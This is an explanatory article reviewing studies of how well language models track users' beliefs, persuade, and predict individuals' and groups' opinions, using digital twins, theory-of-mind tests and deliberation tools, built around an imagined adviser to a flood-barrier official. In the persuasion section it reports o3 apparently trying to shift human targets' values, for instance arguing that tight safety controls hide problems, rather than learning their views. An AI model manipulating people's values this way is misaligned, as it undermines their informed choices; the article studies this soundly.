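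The final version of the study, published in November 2025, covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that", the drop was only 1.6%. Stories about Sally resemble the questions about Mary, so a model could pass them and still fail to acknowledge its own user's false beliefs.

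James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. He tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT asks for more context and explains that the idea is a myth, instead of answering 10%.

ChatGPT may well have registered his belief and answered a different question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found good evidence of this in ten open models. They repeated the task with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones, and with "I vaguely remember" it was 50 points lower. With "I seriously doubt", it was about 14 points higher for false claims. Someone who doubts a false claim is right, so in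 all three cases the models were less likely to acknowledge the user's attitude when it was mistaken.

In many of their written chains of reasoning, the models checked whether the claim was true, although nobody had asked them to. When the claim was false, they answered correctly 25.1% of the time if they had checked it and 75.8% if they had not. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check the facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and three similar expressions. So the models could track the user's belief in many of the cases where they had denied that the user held it. Nguyen and Salim did not test the closed models that most people use, so current chatbots may do better.

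Suppose the official tells her adviser that she seriously doubts the engineers' estimate. If the estimate is sound, a model with this habit may ignore her doubt and defend the figure. The correction might help her, but if she asked the adviser to summarise her position for a colleague, or if it kept notes on her views, it would need to record that she doubted the estimate, whether or not she was right.

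### Finding out what someone thinks

All these tests give the model the evidence it needs. The story says who left the room, and a user who writes "I believe" has stated her belief. But the official has not explained why she opposes the barrier, so her adviser would have to find out. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which the model must find out what it hasn't been told.

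A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them, so there are nine facts to know. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them. The researchers arranged the facts so that the target prefers proposal C at first, would prefer B if it knew everything, and prefers A, the persuader's choice, if it learns only two particular facts. The persuader therefore fails if it reveals nothing or everything. In one game, it can win by revealing that A speeds up development, which the target likes, and that C reduces safety. If it also reveals that B increases both speed and public trust, the target chooses B.

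In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the hidden condition, it has to ask or infer.

Luck seldom works in this game. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two are fatal and five make no difference. A persuader that reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The term outside the brackets is the chance of avoiding both fatal facts. The bracketed term is the chance that a persuader who has avoided them has revealed both necessary facts. The product peaks at about 7.5%, when n is 6.

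Moore and colleagues ran three experiments with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and with human persuaders. In the first, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal given its values and what it had learned. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In the second, the targets were people. The researchers assigned them values and paid them a bonus for choosing well by those values. In the third, people kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

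| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Success of human persuaders | Success of o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Program | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 did very well when it could see the target's mind but no better than chance when the target's mind was hidden. In hidden games, o3 shared too much and asked too few questions. It revealed an average of 5.3 facts per game and asked 4.7 questions about what the target knew or wanted, while people revealed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. People still lost about seven hidden games in ten, and seeing the target's mind did not help them. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 was good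 at calculating which facts would change the target's choice but poor at gathering the information for that calculation, whereas people had trouble with the calculation itself.

With human targets, o3 no longer had this disadvantage. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only in the revealed conditions. Some samples are also small, with the 94% coming from 18 games. The researchers excluded more than 40% of the games in the second experiment and more than half in the third because the target's initial choice didn't fit the target's values.

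o3 did not persuade people by learning more about them. In hidden games it asked an average of 0.4 questions in the second experiment and 0.6 in the third. The researchers also calculated what the program would have chosen after each conversation. In the hidden games of the second experiment, o3 persuaded 51% of its human targets, but the facts it gave them would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

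Part of that difference is harmless. People volunteered information, and when two proposals looked equally good, they may have chosen the persuader's favourite to be obliging, while the program kept to its first choice. Judged by their assigned values, they almost never chose a worse proposal than the program would have. But in some conversations o3 also seemed to be trying to influence people's values, for instance by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

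An adviser could therefore persuade the official to support the flood barrier without learning why she had opposed it, so its success would be poor evidence that it understood her.

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 relies on learned associations between situations and arguments, whereas people can also reason about how beliefs and wants cause choices. They acknowledge that o3 may instead plan badly over several turns, or act as if its partner will volunteer information, as people usually do. The program that played its partner was unusually unhelpful, although an official who prefers to keep her reasons to herself would behave somewhat like it.

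### Have newer models closed the gap?

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and several generations of models have followed it. Newer models do well on related tests, but mostly when they don't have to find out what anyone thinks.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could create specified beliefs in simulated characters by moving objects and sending the characters in and out of rooms. To give Sally a false belief about where a marble is, for example, the model has to send her out of the room before moving the marble. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its success varied more than theirs between settings such as a hospital and a hotel. The characters did nothing unless the model directed them, so the model could work out all their beliefs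 from its own actions.

The same experiment shows that answering questions about beliefs can be easier than acting on them. The researchers turned each task into a story with questions. On tasks involving false beliefs, GPT-5 did about equally well in both forms, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times lower when it had to act. Claude's story score alone would have overstated how well it could act on those beliefs.

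Rocca and colleagues tested models on a coordination game in which two players, each with a profession, see the same four words and win if they pick the same one without communicating. Two of the words each suit one profession, a third loosely suits both, and the fourth is a common word unrelated to either. The instructions state who knows whose profession. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time, whether one or both players knew the other's profession. When neither knew, the sensible choice was the unrelated word, but even Gemini struggled to find it unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most of the 14 models did far worse, often because they confused their own information with their partner's. An adviser would make the same mistake if it had read the latest river survey and assumed that the official had too.

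*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) provides the closest parallel to Moore's hidden condition. GPT-5.4 played repeated games of hide-and-seek, with two hiding places, against programs that formed beliefs about the other player and revised them after each round. The researchers wrote the programs' rules, so they knew exactly what each opponent believed. When they gave GPT-5.4 those beliefs, the share of its choices that matched the best move rose from 66.7% to 96.3%, over 54 decisions. When GPT-5.4 had to infer the beliefs from earlier rounds, its estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. Like o3, it was much better at using a description of someone's mind than at producing one. However, hide-and-seek is very different from a conversation, in which GPT-5.4 could have asked.

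### Do higher scores make a model more helpful?

If story tests measured what an adviser needs, a model that improved on them should become more useful. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both now old models. They tried prompting the models to anticipate the user's needs or to consider her point of view. They also trained the models further on stories about beliefs, in one case by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers.

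On one set of stories, the prompts and the ordinary fine-tuning raised scores by two to five percentage points. Reinforcement learning, which the researchers applied only to Llama, raised that model's score on another set from 60.5% to 80.6%.

Gong and colleagues then simulated conversations in which users worked through maths, physics and moral questions, wrote code or edited documents. None of the techniques produced a statistically significant improvement. On the question-answering tasks, overall accuracy changed by between −1.8 and +0.3 percentage points. Even the version of Llama that had gained twenty points on stories did slightly worse than the original.

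Gains in counselling and emotional support were small. GPT-4o's overall rating on one set of counselling conversations rose from 7.37 to 7.58 with either prompt. Llama's results were mixed, and reinforcement learning lowered its ratings for ethics by 0.35 and 0.40 on the two sets of conversations. The researchers also had 100 people talk to the models about a problem such as academic pressure and rank the replies of different versions, but the participants showed no consistent preference.

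Gong and colleagues suggest that users may not notice marginal improvements. The gains on stories may have been too small to matter, which could explain the results for the prompts but not why Llama's twenty-point gain brought no benefit. Another possibility is that practice on the stories teaches a skill that these tasks hardly use. To help someone fix a program, a model needs to work out what she is trying to do and what she has misunderstood, and practice at tracking who saw an object move may not help much with that. The models may also have already understood users well enough for most of the tasks. A newer model, or training on real conversations, could give a different result.

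### From a story to a conversation

A story test does measure an ability that an adviser needs. Suppose a story says that an official read last year's flood estimate but never saw the revision. A model that can't work out which figure she believes, even with time to reason, is unlikely to do so in a long conversation where the same facts are forty messages apart. Failures need checking, though, because changing the instructions can remove some of them, as it did for Nguyen and Salim.

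A pass is harder to interpret, because the writer of a story has already decided which facts matter and which beliefs are possible. Sally's marble can only be in the basket or the box. The official, by contrast, might doubt the risk, mind the cost or have a reason that her adviser has never considered, and the conversation may give no sign of it. The adviser has to notice that it doesn't know, decide whether it is worth asking, and then use what it learns. Kwon found that a model can detect a user's wish and still ignore it in its reply. A multiple-choice question about the wish would not reveal that failure.

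Researchers could test these abilities more directly by recruiting people to play the official. They could tell half of them to oppose the barrier because of the risk estimate and half because of the cost, and ask them all to reveal their reason only if the adviser asks. The transcripts would show whether the adviser asked a question that distinguishes the two reasons, and whether it then gave the two groups different advice. Moore's second experiment is similar, but the persuader succeeds in it whenever the target accepts the proposal. It would be better to judge an adviser by whether the official got the information relevant to her objection, however she then votes.

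Such a test works because the researchers assign the reasons and can check the adviser's conclusion against them. No one assigns a real official's reasons, so researchers would have to compare the adviser's picture of her with what she says and does, and she may not give the same answer twice.

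## How accurately can a model predict one person's views?

If an adviser predicts that the official will call the engineers' flood estimate unreliable, somebody can check by asking her. Researchers have made many such checks with digital twins, which are language models given data about a real person and told to answer as that person would. The published results use different measures, so a high figure and a low one can both be right. Some twins reach a "normalised accuracy" of 92%, while others show a correlation of 0.20 with the people they imitate, which is weak.

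### What the scores mean

The simplest measure is raw accuracy, the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer as the person. It means little by itself, because most people give the same answer to some questions. If 80% of a council thinks the river floods too often, a model that always answers "too often" will be correct for 80% of the councillors without using any information about them as individuals. Researchers therefore compare a model's accuracy with the score from always giving the most common answer. A model that only matches that score may have learned nothing about the individual.

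People also disagree with themselves. When researchers repeat a question, usually two weeks later, some participants change their answer, and the share of answers that stay the same is called test-retest agreement. Dividing a model's accuracy by this figure gives its normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / test-retest agreement

A normalised accuracy of 1 means that the model matches the person's answers as often as she matches them herself. A model can score higher than this. Suppose that whenever anyone asks the official about the barrier, she has an 80% chance of saying that it costs too much and a 20% chance of saying that it is worth the money. Two of her answers agree if both are "too much" (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are "worth it" (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so she agrees with herself 68% of the time. A model that always predicts "too much" is right 80% of the time,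 so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68, or about 1.18. The model matches her answers more often than she does because its prediction never changes, so only one of the two answers being compared can vary.

If someone gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p, then when asked twice she gives the same answer both times with probability p² + (1 − p)². The best prediction is her usual answer, which is right with probability p. The difference, (2p − 1)(1 − p), is largest when p is 0.75, where the accuracy of the best prediction exceeds retest agreement by 12.5 percentage points.

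Raw accuracy also may not show whether a model can tell people apart. Suppose the official rates her trust in the engineers at 2 out of 7 and a colleague rates theirs at 4. One model predicts 3 for both, and another predicts 3 for her and 5 for the colleague. Both models are off by one point each time, but only the second correctly predicts that the colleague trusts the engineers more. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to explain why it also reports the correlation across people, which measures how closely the predicted answers to each question rise and fall with the real ones from one person to the next.

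Some studies instead calculate a correlation across questions for each person, which tends to be higher. A model that can't distinguish one person from another can still score well on this measure by predicting that everyone trusts doctors more than television, because nearly everyone does.

### Twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built AI twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script from an earlier research project and added its own follow-up questions. The script covered the person's life story, work, health, money and politics, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and circumstances),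 took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The first version of the study used GPT-4o. The latest version uses the same people's answers but runs the main twins on Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers gave the model different amounts of information about each person, from a line of demographics (age, gender, race, ideology and party) to the whole interview plus the person's other survey answers. They always removed the question being predicted. They also dropped 27 survey questions that the interview had asked in nearly the same words, leaving 150.

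| Source of the prediction | Accuracy on the 150 questions |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Twin given a paragraph the person wrote about herself | 59.7% |
| Twin given demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin given survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

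The demographic twins were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer to each question. An adviser that guessed the official's opinions from her age and party would probably do little better than one that assumed she thought like most people. With the interview and survey answers, the twins closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the participants' own consistency.

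Their normalised accuracy was 0.92, but always guessing the most common answer scores 0.75 after the same division, so most of that accuracy requires no knowledge of the individual. The same caution applies to the 85% that made the 2024 version well known, because it was also a normalised accuracy, for GPT-4o twins built from interviews. The latest version gives 83% for such twins on the remaining 150 questions.

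The retest figure of 79.5% is also only a rough limit on accuracy. Suppose every question was yes-or-no and people answered independently each time. If they had firm answers to some questions and tossed a coin on the rest, no model could beat 79.5%. If they wavered equally on all of them, a perfect predictor could reach about 88%. But people may have remembered some of their first answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Park and colleagues suspect this because their participants were more consistent than earlier research on the same survey would suggest.

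On individual questions, a model's predictions can match people's first answers more often than their own second answers do. This happened with GPT-4o on one of the 27 dropped questions, which asked whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year while the participant was growing up. GPT-4o's normalised accuracy on that question was 1.05.

The twins were most accurate on questions about facts and behaviour. Given the interview and survey answers, they got 81% of these right, while people's own answers agreed 85% of the time on a retest. On political attitudes and voting, the twins were right 71% of the time, compared with 78% for the retest and 62% for demographic twins. Part of the reason is that an interview seldom covers a particular opinion. Claude read 200 of the transcripts and found that they stated or implied the answers to 70% of the factual questions but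 only 26% of the political ones. For example, if someone says she has been on disability benefit for 17 years, we can infer that she has no supervisor at work, but not whether she wants more spending on parks.

The official's trust in the engineers is probably closest to the survey's questions about confidence in institutions, such as banks, the press and the scientific community. Those questions were among the hardest to predict. Twins given only the interview got 61% of them right, while people matched their own earlier answers 74% of the time when retested.

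A much shorter interview would have done nearly as well, since randomly removing 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Fine-tuning improved accuracy more than the extra interview text did. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 75.2% after fine-tuning on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions. But an adviser predicting one official's answer to a question will rarely have hundreds of other people's answers to it.

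The twins' probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers they gave a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. This was true even of the demographic twins, which had little information about each person. A forecaster can be well calibrated just by predicting the whole sample's split for every person. On a scale where that strategy scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, the demographic twins scored 0.03 and the twins with interviews and surveys scored 0.28. Calibration therefore has to be judged together with how much a forecast distinguishes one person from another.

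### Choices in games

None of this personal information helped the twins predict what people did with money. Participants played games in which they chose how much money to give to a stranger, entrust to a partner or pay into a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, demographic twins were off by 0.27 on average and twins with the interview and survey by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own second choices differed from their first by 0.21.

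The correlation for twins with the interview and survey was 0.45 when calculated across the five games for each person. This mostly measures whether the twins predicted larger amounts for the games in which people hand over more. The correlation across people within each game was 0.11, compared with 0.44 for the participants' own retest, so the twins barely distinguished generous people from selfish ones.

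No interviewee said in the transcripts how they would play, and Claude found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Both are at stake in the flood official's vote, so a model could correctly predict what she would tell a pollster and still be wrong about how she will vote.

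### New questions for existing twins

Peng and colleagues began with a public dataset, Twin-2K-500, which contains more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. Most of the questions were about personality, and the rest covered demographics, mental abilities, economic preferences and well-known experiments on judgement. The dataset's creators had reported that twins built from it were 72% accurate, or 88% after normalisation, but had not compared them with twins given only demographics.

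Peng and 22 co-authors invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Participants said, for example, whether they would share a news article, apply for a certain job or accept an algorithm that screens job applicants. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions as if it were each participant. The researchers gave partial credit for near misses, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.83.

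| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with the model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding the 500 answers to the demographics made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. It did raise the correlation, so the twins became somewhat better at telling people apart. (Even the model with no personal information has a correlation above zero, because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

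A correlation of 0.197 is still low. If the real and predicted answers both followed bell curves, a twin with that correlation would correctly predict which of two random people would give the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An adviser using such twins to judge which of two councillors was more worried about floods would do only slightly better than chance.

The twins did much better on some questions. When predicting how much people felt they lacked control, for example, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full data, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins did worse than average on political questions and on questions where people may want to make a good impression.

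### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Personal information added 12 percentage points to accuracy in one study and almost nothing in the other. The amount of information can't be the main reason for the difference, since participants in both studies spent over two hours providing it.

The base model is not a good explanation either. Park and colleagues ran their twins on two models, and moving from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by about four points, whatever information the twins had. Adding interviews and surveys to demographics helped by nearly the same amount on both models, 12.1 points with GPT-4o and 12.4 with Claude. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1. Their highest correlation with any setting was 0.232.

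The choice of measure explains some of the difference. Partial credit leaves less room for improvement, because even random answers score 0.629. On the personality test, the interview and survey cut the average error of Park's twins by more than a quarter, from 0.65 to 0.47 on a scale from 1 to 5. Under Peng's scoring, the same improvement is only a rise from 0.84 to 0.88, though that is still far more than the 0.002 that Peng found.

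Correlations differ in the same way. Peng and colleagues point out that the much higher correlations in the 2024 version of Park's study were calculated across questions for each person. In the latest version, twins built from interviews had a correlation of 0.83 for personality by that method, but only 0.56 across people. On survey questions with ordered answers, the correlation across people was 0.57. That figure is an estimate for the opinions underlying the answers, so it is somewhat higher than an ordinary correlation would be. It is still nearly three times Peng's average, so the twins in Park's study did predict better.

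The remaining explanation is how closely the information about a person bears on the question. When Park's survey twins predicted whether someone thinks sex before marriage is wrong, they were given that person's view of sex between teenagers. Peng's twins had to infer a view about hiring algorithms from a personality test. The games are good evidence for this explanation, because the people, the model and the interviews were the same as for the survey questions. The interviews touched on many of the survey questions and helped predict the answers, but they hardly touched on the games and did not help there. Scored in Peng's way, accuracy on the games would be 0.73 with demographics and 0.71 with the interview and survey, much like Peng's own results.

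In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the relevance of information about a person matters, apart from its amount. They interviewed 54 people about health care, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what may be built where). A model then read part of a person's interview and predicted whether that person thought a given factor, such as more accurate technology, would strengthen or weaken the case for a policy. GPT-4o was right 74.7% of the time when it read the person's interview on the same topic, and 58.6% when it read their interview on a different topic, about the same as with demographics alone (58.5%). A model that always gave the most common answer would have been right 65.8% of the time.

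So an adviser might know the official's views on schools in detail and still have little idea what she thinks about the river. But this result comes from a small sample and an old model, and Park and colleagues found that some information about a person's views on one topic helps predict their views on others. Twins built from interviews were about five points more accurate than those built from demographics, even on survey questions that were neither answered in the transcript nor clearly related to it.

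### Patterns in the errors

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which their twins distorted what people think:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins stayed too close to the model's own default answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed from those defaults by 0.175 on average and from the real people by 0.252. Their answers also varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes.
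- Stereotyping: they were closer still, at 0.132, to twins that had only the person's demographics.
- Representation bias: they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- Ideological bias: they were more trusting of other people than the participants were, and more accepting of hiring algorithms.
- Hyper-rationality: they tended to know the right answer when people didn't, and to choose more rationally than people do.

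Hyper-rationality could easily mislead an adviser, because a twin of the official might respond as if she had understood a technical report she had barely read. The twins were not always rational, though. Like people, they favoured a preselected option in a well-known experiment, but they did not do so in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the models had probably learned the published result in training. Tests that use famous experiments may therefore make twins look more human than they are.

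Park and colleagues checked for similar problems with eight measures, which compare the whole set of twins with the whole set of participants.

| Measure | Twins with demographics | Twins with interview and survey | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Distance between the distributions of answers, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
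| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of all variation that lies along one dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Excess of choices that maximise one's own earnings | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

Interviews and surveys roughly halved seven of the eight distortions but removed none of them. In several rows, the twins' opinions are more consistent with one another than people's are. This matters even to an adviser with one user. If the official is conservative, a model with this tendency will too readily predict that she holds the usual conservative view of public spending, and may miss that she opposes the barrier because she wants the money for schools.

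Some of the narrow spread would occur with any method that makes one best guess per question. If someone would say yes 60% of the time, the best guess is always yes, so the method never predicts no. A conventional statistical model trained on other participants' answers had a spread of 0.85, about the same as the twins with interviews and surveys. But it exaggerated the links between questions less than the twins did, so the language model added some distortion.

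The row on experimental effects compares how strongly twins and people reacted to a change in a situation, such as whether somebody caused harm on purpose. Even the best-informed twins typically overstated the effect about fivefold. An adviser with the same fault might predict that rewording a proposal would win over the official when it would barely affect her. The row covers only five experiments, so the factor could be quite different elsewhere.

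With better information, some of the distortions Peng found reversed. Demographic twins agreed with the real person on 61% of survey questions and with a twin that had no personal information on 75%. Twins with the interview and survey agreed with the person on 73% and with the uninformed twin on 64%. They were also slightly closer to the person than to the demographic prediction, and the accuracy gap between education groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7. Peng's twins had plenty of personal information too, so this again suggests that the relevance of the information matters more than the amount.

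Hyper-rationality is the one distortion that did not shrink, but Park's measure of it is narrower than Peng's. It counts only how much closer the twins' average choice in a game is than the participants' to the choice that earns the chooser most. Most of the measured gap comes from the common-pot game, where twins with the interview and survey paid in 56% of their money and people paid in 74%. In the trust game, sending everything would have earned the most on average, but these twins sent 52% and people sent 68%, so the twins were less rational by the same standard. A model with no information about anyone chose 50% in both games, so the twins may have stayed near that default.

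### Predicting changes of mind

Li and colleagues also tested whether models could predict, as an adviser must, how new circumstances would affect a person's opinions. They asked participants, for instance, whether they would support surveillance cameras if the footage were kept for only two days. Participants rated their support from 1 to 10 and the importance of reasons such as privacy from 1 to 5. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points of the participant's rating on the 10-point scale, or within one point on the 5-point scale.

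The best model scored 77.6% on current beliefs and 68.6% on changed ones. Participants who answered again two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 84.8% and 85.7% of the time, respectively. The model came within about 7 points of people's own consistency on current beliefs but fell 17 points short on changed ones, despite the lenient scoring.

Always guessing the most common answer scored 65.8% on current beliefs and 58.2% on changed ones. The best model beat that baseline by 12 and 10 points, so the difference between the two tasks is smaller by this measure. Information about a person improved predictions in both tasks, but it left much more unexplained about how their beliefs would change. Reading more of the interview seemed to help models predict current beliefs but made almost no difference when they predicted changes.

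The retest figures come from only 13 people. For current beliefs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 80.0% to 89.7%, so the best model may be nearly as good as a retest. For changes of mind, it runs from 80.9% to 90.4%, which still leaves a clear gap between the best model and a retest. These changes of mind are people's own predictions of how they would react, and they might react differently if the circumstances really changed. The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now some generations old.

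Li and colleagues also distinguished between misjudging whether an opinion will change and misjudging the direction of the change. On health care, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether an opinion would change only 49% of the time, mostly because it tended to predict no change. It predicted the direction correctly 89% of the time. With the same weakness, the official's adviser could predict that a national grant would make her more favourable to the barrier if it changed her view at all, but not whether her view would change.

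## Can an adviser represent disagreement?

An adviser to a whole council has to represent how the members differ as well as what each of them thinks, and their votes do not always show those differences.

### Facts, values and meanings

Suppose two council members, Ruth and Tom, both vote against the flood barrier, which would cost $50 million and prevent $200 million of damage in a severe flood. Ruth puts the chance of such a flood at 10%, so she expects the barrier to save $20 million, less than it costs. Tom accepts the engineers' figure of 30% and expects it to save $60 million. But the money would otherwise go to schools, and he thinks a dollar spent there does as much good as preventing $1.50 of flood damage, so he would support the barrier only if he expected it to save more than $75 million.

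Ruth would change her vote if a river survey persuaded her to accept the 30% figure, but Tom already accepts it, so the survey would not change his. Tom would vote for a design that cost $35 million, because his equivalent cost would fall to $52.5 million. Ruth would still vote no, since she expects to save only $20 million.

Ruth disagrees with the engineers about a fact, and Tom disagrees with the barrier's supporters about a value. People can also appear to disagree because they understand a question differently. If Ruth counts only floods that reach people's homes, and the engineers count any flood that closes the riverside road, then 10% and 30% could both be right. The adviser could resolve this by asking what each of them means by "severe", but another survey would not help.

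Averages hide these differences. Suppose three council members rate the barrier from 1 to 9. An average of 5 could come from a lukewarm council whose members all gave a 5, or from a split one whose members gave 1, 5 and 9. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, would distinguish the two, since it is 0 for the first council and about 3.3 for the second, but it would not show who gave the 1 or why. The adviser needs to record who gave each rating and, if possible, the reason.

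Some of the spread may also come from people whose own answers vary. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites research in which annotators, who label text for training AI systems, gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time. An adviser should therefore check a surprising rating before treating it as a settled view.

Xu and Jurgens reviewed more than 110 works on disagreement among annotators. They trace disagreement to ambiguous text, the wording or design of the task, and the annotators themselves. They find that researchers have modelled the annotators much more than the other two sources. A system with the same bias might record Ruth's interpretation of the word "severe" as an opinion about the river.

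### Predicting individuals and groups

Early methods treated disagreement as error. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate one true label for each item and an error rate for each annotator. This is reasonable if the question has a right answer, but it makes less sense when people disagree about values.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a system that predicts each annotator's answer separately. The data came from 17,280 people who rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five ratings per comment. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

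To predict a rating, the system combines the text of a comment with the annotator's identity and characteristics such as race, gender and politics. It learns from how that person and similar people rated other comments. A moderator chooses the make-up of a twelve-person jury, for instance six women and six men. The system draws matching annotators from the data, predicts their ratings, and repeats this with many juries to reach a stable verdict. It also shows the individual predictions and can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

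Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a conventional classifier that gives each comment a single score. A version given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so about two thirds of the improvement came from information about individuals. When 16 moderators chose juries, 13.6% of the conventional classifier's decisions changed. Annotators disagreed more often on the comments whose verdict changed (46.4% of the time) than on the rest (37.2%).

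Each annotator had rated at least 20 comments, and an adviser to a council would rarely have that much data on each member. Jury learning also predicts verdicts without the reasons for them. If Ruth and Tom had voted alike on every earlier proposal, the model would have little basis for telling them apart. Whoever chooses the jury can also influence the verdict, and Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately leave out a group that the decision affects.

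According to Xu and Jurgens, more recent systems often predict the whole distribution of answers, and many share information between similar annotators to reduce the ratings needed from each. Xu and Jurgens caution that group membership does not reliably predict how an individual will answer.

Predicting the groups themselves is a different task. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) fine-tuned a language model on more than 12 million published results from about 40 countries. Each result showed how one group, such as people in a certain age band, answered one question. The model starts from a reference, usually the national result, and predicts how the group differs from it. Suppose 40% of a country wants to spend more on flood defences, but 48% of people over 65 do. The model gets the direction right if it predicts any figure above 40% for the older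 group.

Imam, whose company sells simulations based on the model, tested it on 382 group differences from recent opinion surveys, all larger than sampling noise would readily explain. It got the direction right 84.3% of the time. A statistical model that used each group's typical difference from the national figure on earlier questions got 76.8%, and Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got between 79.3% and 82.9%, depending on the prompt. The model's lead over the Claude models is small enough to be chance, and it depends partly on scoring. The Claude models answered in whole percentages, and in 14% to 20% of cases they gave the group exactly the national figure, which Imam counted as half right. When they did predict a difference, they got the direction right 87% or 88% of the time.

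A model that correctly predicts the direction of a difference between groups may still misjudge its size. Across all the recent opinion surveys, Imam's model had only 9.7% less error than a baseline that assumed every group matched the national result. On questions whose wording did not appear in its training data, it was less accurate than the Claude models. A council could use such a system to anticipate that older residents will worry more about floods, but an adviser that used it to predict one older resident's view would be stereotyping, as some digital twins do.

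### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind used predictions about individuals to write statements that a whole group could accept. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

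Participants, usually in groups of five, each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model uses these opinions to draft many group statements. A second, the "personalised reward model", uses one person's opinion to predict how strongly that person would endorse a given draft. It learned from earlier participants' rankings of drafts. If Ruth had written that the engineers exaggerate the risk, the reward model should give a high score to a draft that asks for a second estimate before the council spends anything.

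The system turns each person's scores into a ranking of the drafts and combines the rankings with a voting rule. This simulates an election in which everyone has an equal vote, and the rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

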